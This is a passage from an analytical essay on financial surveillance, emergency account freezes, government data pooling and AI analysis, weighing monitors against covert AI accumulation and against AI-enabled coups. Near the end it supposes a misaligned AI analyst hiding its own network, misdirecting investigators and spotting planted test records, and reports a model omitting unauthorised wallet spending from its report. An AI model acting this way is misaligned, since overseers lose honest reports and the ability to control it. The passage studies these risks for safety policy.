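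The litigation is not over, and the government has applied to the Supreme Court of Canada. The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the application accused the lower courts of judging the government with "20/20 hindsight". The government argued that judges should have asked whether ministers acted reasonably on what they knew at the time, and that the rulings would hamper the response to future crises. This is a fair concern about emergency powers in general, but some of the evidence against the government dates from before the declaration. The intelligence service had not assessed the protests as a threat to national security under the definition in its governing statute, and the head of the RCMP had written in an email that the police had not exhausted their existing tools. She did not get to present that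 view at the ministers' meeting on February 13.

The Supreme Court agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the appeal, along with cross-appeals by the two civil liberties groups that brought the main challenges. One of them, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, accepts that such powers are necessary in extreme circumstances (CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026)). The docket lists filing deadlines up to May 10, 2027 and no hearing date, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the freezes (Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026)).

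Canada's institutions restrained the government. It gave up the powers after nine days, faced a compulsory inquiry and lost twice in court. But the first judgment came 23 months after the last account was released, too late to help anyone whose rent payment had failed. If a government froze an opposition party's accounts nine days before an election, it could win the vote even if it lost every later court case.

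### An international duty to watch charities

Canada used emergency powers written by its Parliament, but governments elsewhere have justified restrictions on charities and campaign groups by citing an international standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). This intergovernmental body sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot order a country to change its law, but its evaluators rate how well each country follows its 40 recommendations, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. Being on the list can make banks and investors more cautious about a country, which gives governments a financial reason to stay off it.

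Recommendation 8 deals with non-profit organisations. The FATF adopted the first version in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, because it feared terrorists were raising or moving money through charities. The early text called non-profits "particularly vulnerable" to this, which encouraged governments to regulate all of them. The FATF dropped that description in 2016 and told countries to focus on the organisations at risk.

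Turkey's parliament passed Law 7262 in December 2020, a year after an FATF evaluation criticised the country's controls. The law's title refers to the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but most of its 43 articles changed other laws, including those on associations and fundraising. If prosecutors charge someone on an association's board with terrorist financing, money laundering or drug trafficking, the interior minister can suspend that person before any conviction. The minister can also temporarily halt the association's activities and must then go to court. The law increased government audits of associations and raised the fines for collecting donations online without permission.

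The Turkish government told critics that it was meeting its obligations to the United Nations and the FATF and protecting charities from abuse. In 2021 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, found that the law's restrictions on associations went well beyond what those obligations required. Amnesty International argued the same year that Turkey was using the FATF's assessment as a pretext, because Turkish prosecutors often bring terrorism charges against peaceful activists.

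Independent courts might have kept such a law within limits, but Turkey's courts have offered critics little protection. Prosecutors accused Osman Kavala, a philanthropist, of financing the anti-government protests of 2013. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2019 that the authorities had detained him to silence him, but he remained in prison, and in 2022 a Turkish court sentenced him to life.

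### India's control of foreign donations

Indian charities need a licence from the home ministry to accept money from abroad. In 2020 parliament tightened the law governing these licences, the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act. Every licensed group must now receive its foreign donations through an account at a single branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, and it may not pass them on to other groups. Using a single branch lets the government see all of these donations and block them there.

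In September 2020 Amnesty's Indian branch shut down after a financial-crime agency froze its bank accounts. Amnesty called the freeze a reprisal for its reports on police conduct in Delhi and on abuses in Kashmir. The home ministry answered that Amnesty had evaded the licensing law by bringing in donations disguised as commercial investment, and that human rights work did not excuse breaking the law. Amnesty is a party to the dispute, so its account of the government's motive needs some caution, but the freeze did close the branch before any court had convicted it.

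Indian courts have sometimes helped individual groups, but in 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the new restrictions, reasoning that nobody has an absolute right to receive foreign donations. Amnesty argued in a 2023 report that India had used the FATF's standards to justify strengthening several laws, which it then used against critics. The FATF's evaluation of India, published in September 2024, was favourable overall but rated the country only partially compliant on Recommendation 8. The evaluation called for measures on non-profits that reflected the actual risk.

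The international standard did not create this hostility to critics. India passed its first law on foreign donations in 1976, under emergency rule and 25 years before the FATF said anything about charities. Turkey's government closed more than a thousand associations and foundations by emergency decree after the failed coup of 2016, without needing Law 7262. Many countries follow the same recommendation without suspending the boards of human rights groups. The standard gave both governments a respectable reason for restrictions they wanted for other reasons, and it made foreign criticism easier to dismiss.

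### The FATF's attempt at a correction

The FATF acknowledged the problem in 2021, when it published the results of a review of its standards' unintended consequences. The review covered the undue targeting of non-profits, human rights, financial exclusion and "de-risking", in which banks drop whole categories of customer to avoid trouble with regulators. It described intrusive supervision of non-profits, restrictions on their funding and bank accounts, and forced closures, and attributed these mainly to countries misapplying the standards. Misapplication is at best a partial explanation, because the FATF's ratings had given governments more reason to fear doing too little than doing too much.

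In November 2023 the FATF rewrote Recommendation 8. Countries must now identify which organisations fall within its definition, broadly those that mainly raise or distribute money for charitable, religious, educational or similar purposes, and assess the risk that terrorists will misuse them. Their measures must be focused, proportionate and based on that risk, and must not unduly disrupt or discourage legitimate work. Charities can cite the new text to their governments, and evaluators can mark a country down for excessive controls. But the FATF cannot strike down a law, and Turkey left the grey list in June 2024 with Law 7262 still in force.

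Events in 2025 give little sign that the new wording has restrained either government. On March 19 Turkish police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival. The authorities also seized a construction company he partly owned, citing reports by financial investigators. Turkey's government says its courts act independently. In September, a day after protests in the Indian region of Ladakh turned deadly, India's home ministry cancelled the foreign-donation licence of an educational group founded by Sonam Wangchuk, the protesters' best-known leader. The ministry cited breaches of the donation rules and had already sent the group a notice about them in August. Neither case relied directly on Recommendation 8, so they are weak evidence about the revision itself. But they suggest that a government can switch to corruption, tax or licensing rules if the rules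 on terrorist financing become harder to misuse.

### When banks drop customers themselves

Banks can also exclude people on their own initiative. In the best-documented political case, the private bank Coutts decided in 2023 to close the account of the British politician Nigel Farage. Farage obtained internal papers showing that the bank had discussed his views and considered them at odds with its values. A law firm's review for the bank's owner later found that the closure was lawful and mainly for commercial reasons, but that his views had also played a part.

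Evidence that this happens often is much weaker. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked banks about account closures between July 2022 and June 2023 and initially reported no case where political views were the main reason. It relied on the banks' own accounts and said it needed to do more work on the data. In the United States, President Trump ordered regulators in August 2025 to look for "politicized or unlawful debanking". That December the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that nine large banks had restricted services to lawful businesses in fields such as oil, firearms and cryptocurrency. These restrictions mostly applied to whole industries and do not show that banks commonly reject individual customers for how they vote.

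A customer whose account is closed may receive only a letter giving the closing date, which doesn't show whether the bank acted on mistaken suspicion or political bias. Farage learned what his bank had written about him because British data-protection law let him demand the file. A similar right to see the reasons for a closure would help other customers tell an error from a political decision.

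## Joined government records and analysis by AI

Governments hold far more records about people than their staff can read. For example, agencies that use FinCEN's portal open few of the cash reports in it, and an unopened report does its subject little harm. The shortage of analysts has therefore limited how many people officials could examine. AI systems that read, compare and summarise records are removing that limit.

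The U.S. Supreme Court recognised in 1989 that scattered records give people some protection. Journalists had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record, which the bureau had compiled from police files around the country. Much of it was already public, but the Court held that he still had a privacy interest in the compilation, because without it outsiders would have had to search courthouses and police stations one by one. The case concerned what the government must release to outsiders and did not stop officials from searching the compilation themselves.

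A rough calculation suggests that AI could make financial reports much cheaper to analyze. FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025. If a person needs half an hour to read one and compare it with other records, reviewing them all would take 2.4 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,300 people, and cost $144 million at $60 an hour. An AI system that did the same job for two cents a report would cost $96,000. The two-cent price is an assumption, but even at a hundred times that price, the system would cost less than a tenth as much as the analysts. Going through the reports again for a different purpose would cost another $96,000 with AI, instead of taking the 1,300 analysts another year.

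Some agencies already use such tools. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes contractors who advertise that they can scan millions of social media posts and summarise the findings with AI. The Department of Homeland Security has confirmed that it uses digital tools to examine posts by visa and green card applicants.

The main US disputes over joined records since 2025 mostly involved ordinary software, so they are better evidence of what officials do once they can combine records than of what AI adds.

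### Treasury's payment files

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, makes 87.8% of the federal government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year. To make them, it holds recipients' names, Social Security numbers and bank details. A payment file can also show what the money is for. *Brief for State Appellees* (Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues, 2026), written for the states that later sued, gives the example of medical care a patient received under Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The bureau checks payments against lists of people who may not be eligible, but the agency that ordered a payment decides whether it should go ahead.

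In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary White House organisation that Elon Musk led in practice. It sent two people to the Treasury: Thomas Krause, the chief executive of a software company, and Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for Musk's companies. Their aims included finding improper and fraudulent payments, a problem the GAO had repeatedly criticised, and helping agencies carry out presidential orders that paused certain kinds of spending.

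Judge Jeannette Vargas, who heard the states' case in New York, describes the second task in *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025). Staff searched incoming payment files for four account codes that might fall under the president's order on foreign aid, then copied the matching files for the State Department to review. Elez helped automate the search. On February 7 it flagged four files, and the State Department cleared them the same day. On February 10 it flagged a fifth, and the State Department asked the bureau not to process it.

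Agencies had sent these records so that the bureau could pay people, and officials were now using them to decide, on policy grounds, whom not to pay. Very few payments were involved, but in about three weeks the team had gained the ability to see most federal payments and help stop them.

The security was poor. The bureau meant to let Elez only view data but mistakenly gave him permission to change one database, which he opened once, under supervision. According to Underwood and colleagues, he also emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet of personal information to people at another agency. After he resigned, the Treasury had to use its logs to reconstruct what he had done. Relying on news reports, the states had also claimed that DOGE was feeding payment data into an outside AI system, but the government submitted evidence rebutting this.

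On February 21, 2025, Judge Vargas barred the DOGE team from the payment systems. She found that the Treasury had probably acted unlawfully by rushing the team in without considering the privacy and security risks. But she refused to stop the team from developing automated ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the exposure of their bank details. In May she gave four more team members access and set conditions for anyone who joined later (Vargas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*). They had to be Treasury employees, report to Treasury officials, and have the same training and vetting as other Treasury staff.

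Those conditions make a leak less likely, but they do little to stop a well-trained, properly vetted official who has been told to find payments to the president's opponents.

The courts never decided whether the Treasury may screen payments for policy reasons. DOGE had broken up by November 2025, and a federal judge dismissed the states' suit in September 2026 (Moore, 2026, *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*). The judge held that the end of DOGE had made the claims about access moot, and that the states had not alleged that they ultimately lost any money (Law360, *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*).

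Other challengers did no better. In March 2025 a judge in Washington declined to block the DOGE team's access to Treasury data, finding no direct evidence that the team's mistakes had led to improper disclosure outside the government (JURIST's *US judge declines to block DOGE team from Treasury data access*). A year later she ruled for the government because the unions and advocacy group that sued had not identified a "final agency action", which the law requires for a challenge to an agency's decision (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026)). In April 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data because the challengers had not shown they were likely to suffer irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access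 Vacated on Appeal* (2026)).

Harm is difficult to prove in such cases because looking at a record has no visible effect on the person it describes. That person can usually show harm only after an official has acted on the record.

### The order against "information silos"

On March 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos", meaning collections of data that one agency keeps from others. He directed agency heads to give full and prompt access to unclassified records to officials chosen by him or by the agencies, and to remove internal rules that hindered sharing. He also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even where a private company holds the data. The stated purpose was to reduce waste and detect fraud and overpayments.

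This is a respectable aim, because an agency that cannot check death records will keep paying people who have died, and one that cannot see other agencies' payments may pay a bill that another has already paid. But agencies could do much of this checking by asking each other narrow questions. A benefits office that needs to know whether a claimant is alive can find out without a copy of the claimant's whole file.

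In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture cited the order when it told states to hand over food assistance records going back to 2020. These records include the names, addresses, Social Security numbers and incomes that states collect from applicants to decide who qualifies. The department said it wanted to check eligibility and find fraud, but it also allowed itself to share the data for law enforcement. In October a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the demand in the states that had sued, because the law on food assistance restricts what governments may do with applicants' information.

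An executive order cannot override a statute, and this one applied only as far as the law allowed. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without that person's written consent, but its exceptions include "routine uses" that the agency itself announces. Agencies can therefore join a good deal of data without asking Congress. The strongest barriers are laws that cover particular kinds of records, and the strictest of these protects tax returns.

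### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The IRS gathers addresses to collect tax. It encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and for years assured them that their information would stay confidential. Congress tightened tax secrecy after the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon. Since then, section 6103 of the tax code has barred the IRS from sharing this information with other agencies except under strict conditions.

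In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal immigration cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, so that the IRS can confirm it has the right person. But if a name and taxpayer number matched, the IRS software accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses, and the government told a judge that one ICE employee received them.

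Four rulings followed:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2025 | District court in Washington | The IRS may share data only in strict compliance with section 6103 |
| February 5, 2026 | District court in Massachusetts | ICE may not view or use the addresses it already has |
| February 24, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington | The written agreement is probably lawful |
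| September 8, 2026 | D.C. Circuit | The procedure the IRS actually used is probably unlawful |

The two appeals rulings are compatible. In February the D.C. Circuit held that section 6103 lets the IRS disclose addresses for criminal investigations, even if the requesting agency wants nothing else, and it declined to read a limit on the number of requests into the statute. In September the court reviewed the actual procedure in a different case. Raymond reports for Reuters that Judge Cornelia Pillard called the failure to require a real address the most egregious violation. The court also objected that the procedure did not limit disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation, as the statute requires. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the court warned that staff who wilfully break this law face civil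 and criminal penalties.

The government has also appealed against the Massachusetts order. It argues that the law authorises the disclosures and that the challengers have no standing to sue (Shaw, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, scheduled a hearing for October 7, 2026.

In a statement quoted by Fox News, the administration described broader uses for shared data. It said that sharing across agencies was essential for identifying violent criminals and security threats, removing people from voter rolls and finding out which public benefits they used. It said the tax information in particular would go towards criminal enforcement. Each aim can be defended, but pursuing them all would combine a person's tax, benefits and voting records into a general file.

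The words "personally and directly engaged" tie the amount of information the government can obtain to the number of officials it has. If each investigator can handle 50 cases a year, 47,289 addresses would require about 950 investigators. The government argued that one officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of the data. The district court rejected the idea that someone who merely passes information on is engaged in the investigation.

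AI could weaken this limit without violating it as openly. Pillard criticised the procedure because it processed millions of records automatically, with no individual review. An AI system could write a separate request for each of the 1.28 million people, check each address and prepare a summary for an officer to approve. Judges would then have to decide whether an officer who approves 500 summaries a day is personally engaged in 500 investigations.

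### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, fell out with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in early 2026 over this kind of analysis. Claude was already in use on classified networks for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The department wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

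Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argued that the law on domestic surveillance had not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people.

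The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. He added that such surveillance was illegal and that the department would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Both sides could have been sincere because they defined "mass surveillance" differently. If it means unlawful surveillance, a contract for lawful uses already excludes it. Anthropic was worried about the government legally buying data and using software to analyse all of it, which the law may permit. A promise to obey the law offers little protection against this if the law sets no limit on it. The third-party doctrine leaves a similar gap in the protection of bank records.

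The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems if Anthropic did not give way. It also threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that these last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of Friday, February 27, according to TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*.

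Anthropic refused. That day Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. A letter confirming the designation reached the company on March 4. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation was legally unsound and covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. He also offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the changeover.

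Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the company's challenge. These early rulings concerned how the government may treat a supplier, so they did not settle whether it may use AI to analyse bought data about everyone.

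The department had a good argument that Congress, rather than Anthropic, should set limits on surveillance. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, who could change the company's terms next year. But Congress had set no clear limit on this use, and the government's threats over a contractual limit would make other suppliers hesitate to ask for one. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard by itself, because an agency can use a competitor or run a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the deadline. After criticism, it said it had added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

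### AI in banks' monitoring

Financial surveillance is moving towards the same kind of analysis, with official encouragement. In 2018 FinCEN and the US banking regulators urged banks to try new ways of detecting money laundering, including AI, and promised not to penalise a bank merely because a pilot project failed. Congress listed the adoption of new technology among the aims of its 2020 anti-money-laundering law. Its 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a steady value) required the Treasury to seek advice on using methods such as AI to detect crime involving digital assets.

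Supporters expect AI to find more crime while bothering fewer innocent customers. Older software flags transactions that match a fixed pattern, such as several cash deposits just below a threshold, and most of those alerts uncover no crime. A model that uses the customer's whole history can avoid flagging a restaurant that deposits cash every Monday. Google, which sells such a system, reported in 2023 that HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with it while alerts fell by more than 60%. Google has an interest in reporting good results, but even half that improvement would spare many people an investigation.

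Better analysis at each bank would not by itself concentrate power, because each model would cover only that bank's customers. If FinCEN ran a similar model on everything it receives, it could examine reports from the whole country, most of which its users now leave unopened.

### The analysts that a search for hidden AI would need

To find the forty companies in the invented case, a government would have to judge an enormous number of weak links across joined records. Checking them by hand could take millions of hours, so any government that seriously attempted this search would probably use AI analysts.

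An AI analyst could help people whom the software wrongly flags. It might recognise a staff savings plan in seconds and discard the file, so that no official reads the employees' bank statements.

But the operator could switch the same analyst from finding companies with a hidden common source of money to finding everyone who pays an opposition party's suppliers. The records would already be joined, and the operator would need no new staff and might need no new law. Logging the new instruction would restrain the operator only if someone independent read the log and could object.

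Human analysts are a check on such orders because there are many of them. If 1,300 people had to search for a party's supporters, some might refuse and one might call a newspaper. David Lebryk, the senior career official at the Treasury, left in January 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to the payment systems, and the press reported it the same day. His departure did not prevent the access, but it gave the public early warning. With AI analysts, a handful of officials could run the search without anyone else knowing. This is one reason some researchers fear AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize or keep power illegitimately.

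The AI analyst might also be misaligned itself. It would see everyone's accounts, know which patterns attract attention and write the reports its supervisors rely on. It could leave its own network out of those reports, or direct suspicion at an investigator who was close to discovering it. No AI analyst is known to have done this, but the OpenAI model that spent tokens from someone else's wallet left the spending out of its final report.

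Supervisors could have a second model check the first, although similarly built models might share faults. Supervisors could also plant records of a fictitious network among the real ones and see whether the AI analyst reported it. This test would expose a careless or incapable analyst, but one that recognised the test could report the planted network and still conceal its own network.

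## Weighing misaligned AI against concentrated human power

If a government built a financial surveillance system to stop covert AI accumulation, an AI analyst could exploit it to hide its own network, or an official could use it to hunt for an opposition party's donors. Whether to build such a system depends on how these dangers compare with the danger it is meant to reduce, and people who have thought hard about it disagree sharply.

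### Surveillance as a condition of survival

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that humanity might need surveillance of everyone to survive. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city this way whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

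His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

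- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- States have no reliable way to solve the most serious global problems together.
- People and governments have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Restricting dangerous materials or information would protect against some black balls. Bostrom thinks general protection would require strong global governance and extremely effective preventive policing. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck. It would send video and sound to AI software, which would alert an officer to anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

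Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and he gives no overall verdict in it. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a harmful faction captured it, there might be nobody left to show that a better system was possible.

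Bostrom's argument about timing is harder to dismiss. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a black ball might give only days of warning, so a government that waited for proof would be too late. A government could instead build the system early and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk that someone uses the system to impose it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. It might, but a panicked government could also take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

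Bostrom's argument for real-time monitoring applies only partly to covert AI accumulation. He wants such monitoring because someone with an easily made bomb might need only hours. The AI system in the invented case took three years to buy its 32% stake, so investigators could have found it in old records. Bostrom also says that where harm builds up slowly, as with carbon emissions, governments can punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Accumulation is slow too, but a single system that escaped might cause a catastrophe. This supports searching records thoroughly more than live monitoring.

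Bostrom's argument also covers only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, and buying 0.8% of a company that makes cooling equipment is not one of them. Searching for the forty companies would therefore require a much broader power than his argument supports.

### How few people a coup might need

Bostrom mentions despots but doesn't explain how someone might become one with the help of AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar do so in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and many of them could refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check in three ways:

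- A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- A senior figure at an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then join a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over.

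Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, audit those systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires access to anyone's bank records. Some would also reduce the risk from misaligned AI, because an auditor who can detect a model's secret loyalty to a chief executive has a better chance of detecting a model's hidden aims of its own.

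Citizens could also lose control of the state without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, many more states could be in that position. Their governments could also use AI to predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

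Kulveit and colleagues warn against relying on the state to fix the economy in these conditions. A government that taxes AI companies and distributes the money, for example, protects people's incomes but gains leverage over everyone who depends on its payments. A payment monitor could create a similar problem. A government that still needs its citizens might build one to keep AI systems from taking over the economy, and a later government that no longer needed its citizens would inherit it.

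This outcome is not inevitable. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such wealth if they exist before it arrives. Still, the danger from a monitor can grow even if nobody changes the monitor. A search for hidden owners would also miss this way of losing control, because the AI systems would run companies openly and with their shareholders' approval. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking totals instead, such as how much AI systems spend without supervision.

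### Defences that need no central controller

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that societies need not choose between surveillance and catastrophe. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers without giving central authorities more power. Against a pandemic, for instance, he would rely on air filters, cheap virus tests, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions.

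He also answers Bostrom's freedom-tag scenario, arguing that the centre is often itself the source of risk. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Any authority can make such a mistake, but the mistake does more damage if everyone has to rely on the same authority.

For AI, Buterin would start with legal liability for users whose AI systems cause harm, and probably also for the companies that supply or develop those systems. He also suggests making owners liable when an AI system hijacks their equipment, so that they have a reason to secure it. He prefers to place liability close to the user partly because this gives companies less reason to demand identity checks, monitor people or close their accounts.

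The threat of a lawsuit would give the investment firm in the invented case a strong reason to audit its own system's logs. But no firm could pay for the damage from an AI takeover, so the threat would not make its owners careful enough.

If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could withhold it from a single newspaper or political party. Account freezes, by contrast, are dangerous largely because whoever controls them can choose the target.

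A general shutdown would also stop most hidden AI systems without anyone having to find them, but someone would still have to notice a reason to trigger it. Each of the three bodies could also stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, which would give that body enormous bargaining power.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* starts from a similar dislike of surveillance but reaches the opposite conclusion, that keeping the most powerful AI in very few hands might be the safest course. If many people controlled AI capable of inventing new weapons, one of them would probably be vicious enough to use such a weapon. Nobody could defend against every new kind of attack, so safety would seem to require watching everyone. Concentrating control would avoid that surveillance, but it would give a few people the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors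 consider a route to a coup.

Much of this disagreement is about whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Defenders have an advantage with money that they would lack against a new virus, because shares and bank balances are legal claims, worth something only while courts, banks and registries recognise them. If investigators discovered the forty companies, a court could freeze the whole 32% stake in a day. The AI system becomes much harder to stop once it has converted its money into computers under its own control, political influence or weapons. A late discovery may therefore still be useful if it comes before then, which weakens the case for examining every payment as it happens.

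In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues from history that no single entity should be in charge, including a well-behaved AI. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and that the US National Security Agency faced real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. In his view, people later realised that the loss of freedom had not been worth it. These examples are good evidence that frightened governments overreach, but weaker evidence about a danger that could end a society's ability to correct its mistakes, since neither the spies nor the terrorists came close to doing that.

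### A rule for comparing the dangers

A simple decision rule makes it easier to see where these people disagree. Monitoring is worth having if

*a* × *L*(AI) > *b* × *L*(state) + *C*.

All the terms refer to the same period, for example the next twenty years:

- *a* is how far the monitoring lowers the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI.
- *b* is how far it raises the chance of lasting tyranny.
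- *L*(AI) and *L*(state) are how bad those two outcomes would be.
- *C* is the everyday cost to liberty if neither happens, including wrongly frozen accounts and donations that people are afraid to make.

*a* is the chance of AI takeover without monitoring, multiplied by the share of that risk that depends on hidden money and by the chance that the monitor finds the money and someone stops the system in time. Suppose the chance of takeover without monitoring is 2%. If half of the risk depends on hidden money and the monitor succeeds half the time, it removes a quarter of the risk, so *a* is 0.5 percentage points. If only a quarter of the risk depends on hidden money and the monitor succeeds one time in five, it removes a twentieth of the risk, so *a* is 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are made up, and nobody has good estimates to replace them.

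If the two losses are equal and *C* is zero, *b* has to stay below *a*. One way to put a figure on *C* is to ask what extra chance of catastrophe people would accept in order to live without the monitoring. If they would accept one chance in 2,000, *C* is worth 0.05 points:

| Share of AI risk removed | *a* | *b* must stay below (no everyday cost) | *b* must stay below (*C* worth 0.05 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
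| A quarter | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.45 points |
| A twentieth | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.05 points |

The everyday cost hardly matters if the monitor works well, but it halves the acceptable rise in tyranny risk if the monitor works poorly.

Suppose the chance of lasting tyranny is already 4%. Ignoring everyday harms, a good monitor would be worth having if that chance stayed below 4.5%, and a weak one only if it stayed below 4.1%. The case for a weak monitor therefore depends on telling a 4% chance of tyranny from a 4.1% chance, which no political scientist can do.

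### Which takeover would be worse

The assumption of equal losses is doubtful. Setting aside everyday costs, a monitor is worth having only if *b*, the tyranny risk it adds, is below *a* × *L*(AI) / *L*(state). If AI takeover would be three times as bad as lasting tyranny, a monitor that cuts takeover risk (*a*) by 0.5 points could add up to 1.5 points of tyranny risk and still be worth having. If takeover would be only half as bad, the limit would be 0.25 points.

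Davidson leans towards the second view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas AI developers can reward good behaviour and monitor their systems much more closely than anyone can monitor a person. A person willing to seize power is also likely to be more ruthless than average, and may be vengeful or sadistic. AI systems with strange aims might waste the future but would have less reason to torment anyone. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be very competent, and so less likely to make a disastrous mistake afterwards.

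He also gives reasons to doubt this. An AI takeover would mean the developers' methods had badly failed, so the system's values might be worse than those of AI systems in general. Future systems may also learn mainly from automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness and honesty. He replies that a system could fail to accept human control and still have absorbed some decent values.

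Davidson mainly compares what each kind of ruler would do with the long-term future. Someone who cares more about people alive today might well rank the losses differently, because an AI system might let everyone die if it had no use for them, while most dictators want people to rule. The evidence is too weak to justify a confident ranking, so the case for a programme is poor if it depends on AI takeover being several times worse than human dictatorship.

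How long a tyranny lasts also matters. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that people who gained power through AI could use it to secure their rule, so the harm might last a very long time. Many abuses of financial powers are much more limited. For example, a government might use a financial monitoring system to win one unfair election, then lose power ten years later.

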